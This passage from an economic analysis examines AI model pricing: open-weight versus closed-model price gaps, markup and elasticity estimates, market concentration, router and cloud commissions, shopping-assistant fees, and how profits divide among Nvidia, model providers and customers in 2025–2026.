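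The theory also predicts that when cheap models with published weights arrive, users with low demand will switch to them and users with high demand will stay, so the seller should cut prices for those in the middle. OpenAI's large price cuts on Sol fit this prediction, but its even larger cuts on Luna do not, and suggest that it was unwilling to give up its lightest users.

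## The price gap between closed and open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish what it costs to run their models, so outsiders cannot calculate their markups. Open-weight models offer an indirect way to estimate the cost. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so any company with enough computers can become an inference host, which runs the model and sells its output. Hosts of the same model sell the same product and did not pay to train it, so competition should push their prices towards the cost of serving it. Card networks' costs cannot be estimated this way, because each network is the only seller of its own payments, as Visa is of Visa payments.

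Closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, have few sellers. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, but only two sellers of GPT-5, OpenAI and Microsoft. All the sellers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price. Hosts of open-weight models changed their prices in 10.5% of weeks in 2025, weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

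Hosts' prices are only a rough guide to what it costs to run a model. Prices for the same open-weight model vary widely, partly because some hosts run it several times faster than others. A host may also use a simplified version that is cheaper to run, or sell at a loss to attract customers.

### A discount of about 90%

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. They measured quality with an index of eight benchmarks and also allowed for differences such as how much text a model can read at once. Open-weight models were 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score, and alternative calculations gave 85% to 91%. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) again put the gap at about 90% in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of the paper, which uses only OpenRouter's data. The 2025 version also used records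 from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open-weight model with the same benchmark scores costs $1. If either model costs $1 to serve, the closed model's markup is 90% of its price. If the closed model is larger and costs $4 to serve, its markup is 60%. Its developer also has to recover the cost of training, which the host of an open-weight model never paid. A gap this wide therefore suggests a high markup but does not show that the developer makes an economic profit.

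Most customers did not choose the cheaper open-weight models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that these models stayed below 30% of tokens on OpenRouter, but in their weekly figures the share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

Customers changed models often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none existed in February. But some of this turnover involved no change of supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival companies' models barely changed.

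Few companies in the Azure records for mid-2025 divided their work between models. Slightly more than half used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their use to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only experimenting with the rest. These figures probably understate how many companies used several models, because Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models and its records would not show purchases made elsewhere. A company that uses one model at a time can still put pressure on prices if it is willing to switch.

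### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue estimated what customers could have saved by switching to open-weight models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models on OpenRouter that had a cheaper open-weight rival with a higher benchmark score. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but customers used it far more.

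They then calculated how much spending on OpenRouter would fall if all use of the outperformed closed models moved to these rivals. The results ranged from 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement. Applying their preferred figure, 70.6%, to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year. Under other estimates of the market's size, the saving could be as much as $48.3 billion.

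The percentage is more informative than the dollar figure, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market and its customers may not be typical. The $35.1 billion is a projection from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. The calculation also holds prices fixed. If most customers left, closed providers would probably cut their prices, and hosts might run short of computers and raise theirs.

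Nagle and Yue note that customers could have gained part of the saving without open-weight models, by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model. They also did the reverse calculation, estimating how much more users of open-weight models would pay if those models disappeared. The increase was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, partly because open-weight models were used much less, and partly because many of their users could have moved to closed models that cost less than the most popular ones. This estimate leaves out any effect of open-weight models on closed models' prices.

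The estimate's main limitation is that it treats price and benchmark scores as the only things that matter to customers. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe the $24.8 billion as a measure of how much the other factors are worth. It is a loss to customers only to the extent that they chose closed models by mistake.

### Why customers pay more

Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that researchers could check.

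| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss | Customers prefer them in blind tests on their own work |
| Closed providers offer more reliability and legal protection | Customers pay much more for the same open-weight model from a host with strong guarantees |
| Switching is costly | New customers choose open-weight models more often than existing customers with the same needs |
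| Customers act from habit or false beliefs | Customers switch when someone shows them a cheaper model that suits their work |

A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price if someone has to check the work. Suppose a closed model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open-weight model costs 10 cents and succeeds 75% of the time. If a computer can check the results for free, a success costs $1.11 on the closed model and 13 cents on the open-weight one. If an engineer has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the closed model is cheaper, at $6.67 per success compared with $6.80.

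The evidence on quality is ambiguous. Many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which scored higher on benchmarks and cost almost the same. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ in ways benchmarks do not measure. But these customers may have stayed because they had already adapted their software to the older model.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found a similar pattern. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. The study suggests that the model was the first to solve these users' problems, and that they then built their work around it. If so, customers chose the model for its quality and stayed partly because of switching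 costs.

Users can switch models by changing a setting, so the main work is rewriting and retesting instructions that suit one model's quirks. Legal protection is harder to assess from usage data. Demirer and colleagues found that, among hosts of the same open-weight model, faster ones charged more, but other measures of service had no clear relationship with price.

Some customers are misinformed about open-weight models. Nagle and Yue spoke to organisations that believed an open-weight model would reveal their data to competitors. Others feared that foreign agents could read what they sent to a foreign model, even when it ran on their own computers. These conversations don't show how common such mistakes are.

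A provider can keep its price far above cost only if something stops customers from leaving. Any of these four explanations could be what stops them, so they are possible sources of market power rather than alternatives to it. Even a provider with a better model may charge a high markup. Whether that markup is more than it needs to recover its training costs is a separate question.

The clearest test of the markup would be for a developer to publish the weights of a model it had been selling as closed. The model's quality and serving cost would stay the same, so a large fall in price once hosts began to compete would show how much of the old price was markup. A weaker test is to see what happens when a similar open-weight model appears. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) notes that DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1.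 Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. Market power probably explains some of the difference, but Du's conclusion depends on the two models costing about the same to run and on DeepSeek not selling at a loss.

### Open-weight models take most of the tokens

Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Their share on another router, run by the software company Vercel, was 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Much of this open-weight use is of models from Chinese developers, which processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter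 for 30th Straight* (2026).

Closed models lost share, but their use still grew. OpenRouter's weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the year, with use of closed models growing about 15-fold and use of open-weight models more than 100-fold. Most of the new use came from agents, so the change in shares is weak evidence of whether existing customers found it easy to switch.

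Closed models kept nearly three-quarters of the spending with 22% of the tokens, so they earned roughly ten times as much per token as open-weight models. Habit and ignorance are less convincing explanations than they were in 2025, because anyone can see in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* that DeepSeek's models are the most popular. Customers seem to pay for closed models where they expect better results and use cheap models for bulk work. To confirm this, researchers would need to check whether individual customers divide their work this way, since the total shares could also reflect two separate groups of customers.

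OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November. Providers cut their prices in 2026, but the average also fell because customers moved towards cheaper models and agents' rereading added more tokens billed at the low cache-read price. The 84% figure therefore doesn't measure how much any particular model's price fell.

Estimates of the current gap differ because they compare different things. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter in November, found that the median closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open-weight one. That is equivalent to an 82% discount for open-weight models, with no stated adjustment for quality. The ratio had shown no clear trend since 2023.

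The gap is smaller among the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. A 40% discount leaves much less room for a markup than a 90% discount. But the best open-weight models may be priced above what hosts spend to serve them, especially when they are new and few hosts offer them.

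### A 91% markup that cannot be right

Economists can also estimate a markup from how customers respond to prices. The rule is that a firm's most profitable markup is 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales lost when the price rises 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity by comparing hosts that sold the same open-weight model on the same day, after allowing for lasting differences between hosts. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.11% more tokens (standard error 0.22).

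An elasticity of 1.1 implies a markup of 91%, but this does not confirm the 90% price gap, because the estimate comes entirely from hosts of open-weight models, the cheaper side of the gap. A 91% markup would mean that a host charging 20 cents per million tokens spent less than 2 cents on serving them. If twenty rivals sold the same model, any of them could charge 10 cents, win a large share of the business and still have a markup of more than 80%, so competition would soon push the markup below 91%.

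Demirer and colleagues measured how use changed as prices moved from day to day. It is an error to use this short-run response in a rule that needs the long-run one, because many customers need time to test another host before they move, or do not check prices every day.

Suppose a host sells 100 billion tokens a day at 20 cents per million, and each million costs 15 cents to serve. Its markup is 25% of the price, and it earns $5,000 a day before fixed costs. It then raises its price to 22 cents.

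| | Tokens per day | Margin per million | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 billion | 5 cents | $5,000 |
| First days, after losing 11% of sales | 89 billion | 7 cents | $6,230 |
| Months later, after losing 40% of sales | 60 billion | 7 cents | $4,200 |

Someone with data from only the first days would calculate an elasticity of 1.1 and conclude that the host should have charged far more. The host keeps its price at 20 cents because it expects the larger loss that would come later. A short-run elasticity can therefore make a competitive firm look like a monopolist.

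The estimate has other problems as a measure of market power. When customers do not pick a host, OpenRouter's software chooses one for them, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from its formula rather than customers' decisions. Hosts may also raise prices when demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. And a host whose computers are running at capacity has no reason to cut its price, even if a cut would attract many customers.

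The calculation is weak evidence because some of the elasticity estimates imply impossible markups. Before allowing for differences between models, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55. The rule then gives a markup of 182% of the price, which would require the cost of serving a customer to be negative. Even their preferred estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, and any value below one implies a markup above 100%.

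Demirer and colleagues used the estimate to examine whether cheaper tokens would increase total spending on AI, not to calculate markups. Total spending rises only if the elasticity for the whole market is above one. The elasticity for a single host is always higher than the market's, because a host that cuts its price also takes business from other hosts. Since even the elasticity for hosts was barely above one, they concluded that price cuts were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

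### Why cheaper models are not used much more

Aubakirova and colleagues report a much weaker relationship between price and use. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed providers can charge high prices for important work.

Their figure compares different models, so it does not measure how customers respond to a price change. Suppose a weak model costs $1 and a much better one costs $10, and customers use both equally. A line drawn through the two points is flat, as if price did not matter. Yet each model might lose most of its customers if its price doubled while the other's stayed the same. Better models attract more customers but also cost more, so the effects of quality and price on usage offset each other.

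Demirer and colleagues' estimate rose from 0.55 to 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model instead of mixing different models. Closed providers may well have the pricing power that Aubakirova and colleagues describe, but a nearly flat line across models would appear whether or not they had it.

### Is the market becoming less concentrated?

Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in percentage points. Squaring gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Du estimates that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is roughly the change from a market of two equal firms to a market of five.

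Most of the fall came from OpenAI, whose estimated share dropped from 65% to 34%. That reduced its contribution to the index from 4,225 to 1,156. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

Du calls the market moderately concentrated and sees less need for regulators to intervene. That label depends on an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. American competition authorities lowered the threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so a market that scores 2,086 still counts as highly concentrated. Du also had no sales data and estimated market shares from indirect evidence, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact scores.

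Measured concentration also depends on what one counts. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic earned $2.7 million of the roughly $4.4 million that customers spent through OpenRouter on the ten leading developers' models. A concentration index based on that revenue is roughly 4,300, about twice Du's latest figure. Customers with a particular task may also have fewer good options than the market-wide figure suggests. Demirer and colleagues calculated token-based scores of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming and several other uses in 2025.

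Figures from routers leave out most of the market. They exclude, for example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Router customers are often start-ups and programmers who like to compare models, so they probably switch more readily than large companies do. Nagle and Yue expect the use of open-weight models to be even lower among other customers. If that is still true, closed providers face less price pressure than OpenRouter's recent figures suggest.

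## Commissions charged by AI routers and shopping assistants

Some firms in the AI market are intermediaries, like Visa or Booking.com. Routers give customers access to many models through one account, cloud companies resell models to businesses that already rent computers from them, and shopping assistants help people find and buy products. Customers pay the router's fee, while model providers pay the cloud companies. Merchants paid OpenAI a commission on sales in ChatGPT until the company changed its approach in early 2026.

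### What OpenRouter charges

OpenRouter sells tokens at the providers' list prices and charges a fee when customers buy credits. In *Simplifying our platform fee* (2025), OpenRouter set this fee at 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents, and promised lower costs on most purchases. The fee on a $100 order fell from $5.61 to $5.50, but on a $1,000 order it rose from $52.98 to $55. In late November 2026, OpenRouter's pricing page still listed 5.5% for its Standard plan, with 8% for its Business plan and negotiated rates for large companies.

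Customers can also use their own access key, so that the model provider bills them directly and OpenRouter only passes on their requests. In June 2025 OpenRouter charged 5% of the requests' list price for this service. It now charges nothing on the first $25,000 of use each month and 5% on the rest.

| Monthly use at list price | $25,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on Standard credits | $1,375 | $5,500 |
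| Fee on Business credits | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Fee with the customer's own key | none | $3,750 |
| Buying direct from the provider | none | none |

The free allowance used to be a million requests a month, according to OpenRouter's *October 2025 BYOK platform fee update* (2025). The new $25,000 allowance covers the same number if requests average 2.5 cents each. In the coding job priced earlier, each step costs about 5.7 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, so the new rule cuts that customer's free requests by more than half. A customer who sends short questions to cheap models gets more free requests than before.

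### Why router fees stay low

A router's customer pays $105.50 for tokens that the provider sells for $100. Buying direct is visibly cheaper, so there is no price coherence. The customer who chooses the router is also the one who pays its fee, and can leave by changing about one line of code.

OpenRouter also faces pressure from rivals. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) names Vercel, which runs a public router, and Kong, which sells routing software that companies run on their own systems. Vercel launched its router in 2025 with no markup on tokens. That price is weak evidence of what routing costs, because Vercel also sells web hosting and may be using the router to attract customers.

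A fee of 5.5% could still include a large markup, because forwarding a request costs little, though OpenRouter also has to cover payment costs. If it pays 2.25% to accept a card, as the large retailer in Wang's example does, it has about 3.25% left for other costs and profit.

The fee also depends on the price of the tokens rather than the work of routing them. A million output tokens cost $40 on Fable 5.2 and 50 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so OpenRouter earns $2.20 on the first and less than 3 cents on the second. Chen and Ritter objected to the 7% IPO fee for a similar reason. But a company could hardly go public without a bank, whereas OpenRouter's customers can buy expensive tokens directly. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token had fallen by about 60% by June 2026, as customers moved to cheaper models.

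OpenRouter's fee changes for customers who use their own provider keys are the best evidence that the threat of leaving limits the fee. These customers can leave most easily because they already have accounts with the providers, and OpenRouter stopped charging most of the smaller ones.

### What cloud companies keep

Anthropic pays much more to the cloud companies that resell its models. Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft share prospectus and calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of the $2.16 billion in sales made through their clouds in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). At the 2025 rate, the cloud companies would have kept about $1.25 billion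 of sales in those six months.

The arrangement resembles hotel booking more than routing. The clouds charge Anthropic's list prices, so a business with an Amazon account gets no lower list price by buying direct, and Anthropic bears the commission. Anthropic could try to attract these customers with a lower direct price, but a contract may prevent this, or Anthropic may simply prefer equal prices.

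Anthropic also has reason to avoid a quarrel with Amazon and Google. Both own stakes in the company, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and they supply much of its computing while selling models of their own. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and terms, which could affect how much computing they give it and how actively they promote Claude. Hotels had a similar worry about booking sites that ranked them lower for offering discounts elsewhere.

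The commission may depend on the seller's costs. 張 (2026), in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀*, reports that Amazon, as a reseller, gets half of the gross profit after Anthropic pays for computing. If so, Amazon would keep 20 cents of a $1 sale that cost 60 cents to serve. If the cost fell to 40 cents and the price stayed the same, Amazon would keep 30 cents for the same work.

Whether 16% is too much depends on how many cloud customers would otherwise have bought directly from Anthropic. Cloud providers deserve credit for customers that Anthropic could not have reached, and their growing share of sales suggests there are many. But that share would also grow if existing customers moved their purchases to the cloud for convenience.

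Accounting differences can make AI companies' gross margins misleading to compare. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the cloud keeps 16 cents of a one-dollar sale and serving the customer costs 40 cents, Anthropic's gross margin is 60%. A company that counted only the 84 cents it received as revenue would report 52% for the same sale.

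### OpenAI's 4% commission and its withdrawal

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants paid what the company called a small fee on each purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). From late January 2026, the fee was 4% for merchants on Shopify, a service for running online shops. Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026) put the total at about 7% with payment processing, and more for merchants who used an outside processor. Merchants had to opt in, according to Lagonsin's *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (2026).

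OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout, and by March it had a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On 13 November it returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called dots, buy things for their users. So far, only American ChatGPT Pro subscribers can use it, and they must approve every purchase. OpenAI takes no cut for now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, citing CNBC.

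Shopify also began offering its merchants' products through Google's and Microsoft's assistants in January. It is unclear what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity now charge merchants for sales in a chat, so rivals' fees cannot yet be compared. OpenAI's fee drop from 4% to zero is weak evidence that it lacked market power, because companies often charge nothing for a new service until people depend on it.

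Merchants could have gained from the 4% commission if ChatGPT had brought them enough new customers. Constantinescu (2026) interviewed Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy, who argued that merchants should judge the fee by the kind of buyer it brings rather than compare it with the cost of accepting cards. Suppose a merchant earns a margin m on each sale before a commission f. It earns m − f on each new customer and loses f on each customer who would have bought anyway. Joining pays if the share of new customers is above

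f/m

With a margin of 30% and a commission of 4%, the share has to exceed about 13%. Many of the new customers will have come from other shops, as some of the grocer's did when it began accepting credit cards, so this is harder to reach than it sounds.

### How merchant commissions could raise everyone's prices

Edelman and Wright's argument about card fees could apply to shopping assistants if merchants paid commissions again. Suppose a shop wants to keep $100 on an item, charges every customer the same price and passes its costs on in full. If a share s of its customers buy through assistants that charge a commission f, its price is

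100/(1 − sf)

Assistants compete for users, so they spend the commission on better service. A service that costs $4 to provide may be worth more or less than $4 to the shopper, unlike $4 of cash back. The table shows how much shoppers gain or lose at a 4% commission, compared with having no assistants.

| Share of shoppers using assistants | Price | Someone who buys direct | User who values the service at $2.50 | User who values it at $6 |
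|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $0 | | |
| 25% | $101.01 | −$1.01 | +$1.49 | +$4.99 |
| All | $104.17 | −$4.17 | −$1.67 | +$1.83 |

Shoppers who buy direct can avoid their $1.01 loss by using an assistant, even if the service is worth only $2.50 to them. Once everyone has switched, shoppers who value the service at $2.50 are $1.67 worse off than they were at the start.

As with cards, a rival with a lower commission would not solve the problem, because its users would still pay the same shop prices and it would have less money to spend on serving them. But if people valued the service at $6, everyone would be better off even with the 4% commission, so the fee alone cannot show whether it is harmful.

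### Which conditions hold today

The most important condition is not met because OpenAI charges merchants no commission. Only paying subscribers can use ChatGPT Wallet, so the people who choose the service also pay for it.

Equal prices are likely even without a parity clause. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) says that merchants keep control of their prices and deal directly with the buyer. An agent that buys from a merchant's own website will normally see the same price as any other visitor. OpenAI is helping merchants recognise its agents so that security systems don't block them, and this could also let merchants charge the agents a different price. Most merchants probably wouldn't, judging by how few add a surcharge for cards with high fees.

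Some large companies can refuse assistants altogether. Constantin reports that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets. Other retailers advertise through AI services but complete the sale themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (2026). Smaller shops can now get AI shopping agents for their own websites, as PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes.

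Shops lose little by refusing to pay commissions while assistants bring in few sales, but that could change. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that orders from AI shopping on Shopify have grown 15-fold, although tests found that checkouts and refunds were not ready for agents. A shop can turn down a 4% commission if assistants bring in 1% of its sales, but it might have to accept if they bring in 25%, especially if most shoppers use only one assistant. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure doesn't show how many also shop through a rival assistant.

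Card fees already apply to these purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their existing card rewards, so merchants still pay for those rewards through interchange. Assistants could raise this cost. If shops charge the same price for every card, an agent seeking the best deal for its user should pick the card with the highest rewards, which usually costs merchants more.

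### Could assistants lower prices instead?

Assistants can compare many shops in seconds, which may force the shops to compete harder. Suppose this competition leaves the shop in the example keeping $97 instead of $100. If everyone used an assistant with a 4% commission, the price would be $101.04, or $1.04 more than before. Shoppers would gain if the time they saved was worth more than that. At a 2% commission, the price would be $98.98, and they would gain even if they put no value on their time.

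Assistants could also weaken price coherence by finding the cheapest place to buy. A hotel might charge €100 on a booking site that takes a 15% commission and €95 on its own website. Many travellers never check the hotel's website, but an assistant could check it every time. The guest would save €5 and the hotel would keep €95 instead of €85. To win the booking back, the site would have to cut its commission to about 10.5%, so that the hotel could charge €95 there and still keep €85.

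This works only if sellers charge different prices and the assistant looks for the lowest one. An assistant that earned a commission from the booking site but nothing from the hotel's website would have a reason to leave out the hotel's cheaper offer. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases, but since February 2026 it has sold advertising in ChatGPT, which shows sponsored products beside relevant answers, so it could still gain from steering users towards merchants that advertise. If it charged commissions again, it would earn none when someone chose a product in ChatGPT and bought it elsewhere. Booking sites used the same problem to justify parity clauses, but OpenAI would have a weaker case because it also earns money from advertising.

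## How the gains from AI divide among chip makers, model providers and users

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while Nvidia, which designs the chips that many leading AI models run on, kept more than half of its revenue as profit. People arguing about who benefits from AI often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that a few firms make most of the sales, that those firms earn economic profit, and that they keep most of the value AI creates.

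Suppose a company spends $1 million on tokens for work worth $5 million to it. The model provider spends $900,000 of that $1 million on computing. The chip makers and cloud companies that supply it have costs of $400,000, including a normal return on their capital.

| | Receives | Gives up | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | $5.0m of work | $1.0m | $4.0m | 87% |
| Model provider | $1.0m | $0.9m | $0.1m | 2% |
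| Chip makers and cloud companies | $0.9m | $0.4m | $0.5m | 11% |

Even if this provider made every AI sale in the world on the same terms, it would keep only 2% of the gain. The customer may not keep its $4 million for long. If its competitors use the same tools, competition will push prices down and pass the gain to the people who buy from these companies. The table also leaves out any workers who lose income because AI now does their tasks.

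### Why a provider can mark up every token and still lose money

Training is a fixed cost, but a provider has to pay it again for every new model. In the next example, a provider spends 40 cents on serving for each dollar of sales, a markup of 60% of the price. Each new model costs three times as much to train as the one before and brings in three times the revenue. In the third year, training costs stop growing.

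| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $30bn | $90bn |
| Serving cost | $4bn | $12bn | $36bn |
| Training next year's model | $15bn | $45bn | $45bn |
| Profit or loss | −$9bn | −$27bn | +$9bn |

The model on sale in year 1 cost $5 billion to train the year before. It brings in $6 billion after serving costs, a $1 billion profit over its life. The company still reports a $9 billion loss in year 1 because it is already paying for a much larger successor. In year 3 the company reports a profit, although its markup has not changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar argument about the industry's losses.

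The argument works only if each model sells for long enough to recover its cost. If a rival's better model took its customers after six months, the year 1 model would bring in $3 billion instead of $6 billion and never recover its $5 billion cost. A provider that has to train a new model every few months to keep its customers should count training as an ordinary running cost, and its losses will continue after growth stops.

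### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the figures for the same quarter from Anthropic's prospectus.

| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
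|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn | about +$2.2bn | about +$2.5bn |
| As a share of revenue | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. The adjusted figures also leave out real costs. OpenAI's adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. That loss included $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares, which is unrelated to the price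 or cost of tokens.

OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters while its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion. It may still have made money on the extra sales, because much of the extra spending could have gone to training.

Anthropic's computing costs put rough limits on its markup. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If all of that went on serving customers, the markup over computing costs was 52%. If half went on training, it was 76%. At last year's rate, cloud companies' commissions would lower both figures by about eight percentage points. Two quarters earlier, Anthropic earned only about 67 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing.

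Those markups are based on the average cost of computing, but the cost of serving one more customer can be much higher or lower. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought under short-term deals, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. When the long-term capacity is full, an extra customer uses the more expensive short-term capacity, so the markup on that customer is smaller than the average.

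The opposite would happen if demand fell. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large computing deals, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic would still have to pay for computers that sat idle, so it would gain from serving extra customers at almost any price. If its rivals were in the same position, prices could fall well below what any of them needed to recover their costs.

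Anthropic's accounts already show some pressure on prices. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5% of the third-quarter total. The full effect is probably larger, because Anthropic made its biggest cuts in September, near the end of the quarter.

### Losses now and market power later

A company that loses money may still have customers who can't easily go elsewhere, since a loss shows only that it spends more than it earns. It may be spending heavily because it hopes customers will eventually find it hard to leave.

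Suppose four equally matched companies are competing in a market that one of them will end up dominating, earning an economic profit of $50 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $500 billion on the day it begins. Each company has a one-in-four chance of winning, so each would be willing to lose up to $125 billion to stay in the race, or somewhat less if the prize is years away. Together they could lose as much as the winner later gains. They would then earn no economic profit on average, but the market would still end in a monopoly, and users would face high prices after years of low ones.

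The plan fails if the winner cannot keep its customers after raising its price, in which case its losses only pay for cheaper AI. The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether the companies are following this plan or cutting prices to survive, because both would produce much the same figures.

Investors expect large profits. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). These valuations are weak evidence of market power, because investors may be wrong, and they may be counting on a much bigger market or lower costs than rivals rather than on captive customers.

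### Nvidia's profits

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Its revenue was about four times the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its net income was 56% of revenue, but net income can include gains on investments in other companies, so some of this profit may not have come from chips.

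Nearly all of it must be economic profit, however one measures the capital. Even if Nvidia's investors had $300 billion tied up in the business and required a 10% annual return, that return would account for only $7.5 billion a quarter.

Scarcity explains part of the profit. When buyers want more chips than the industry can make, prices rise, and even a small seller in a competitive market would earn a windfall. Such windfalls shrink as factories expand, but Nvidia has kept its high margins through several years of rapid expansion, which suggests that it also has market power. In 2023, it supplied about 90% of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to a June 2026 OECD policy brief.

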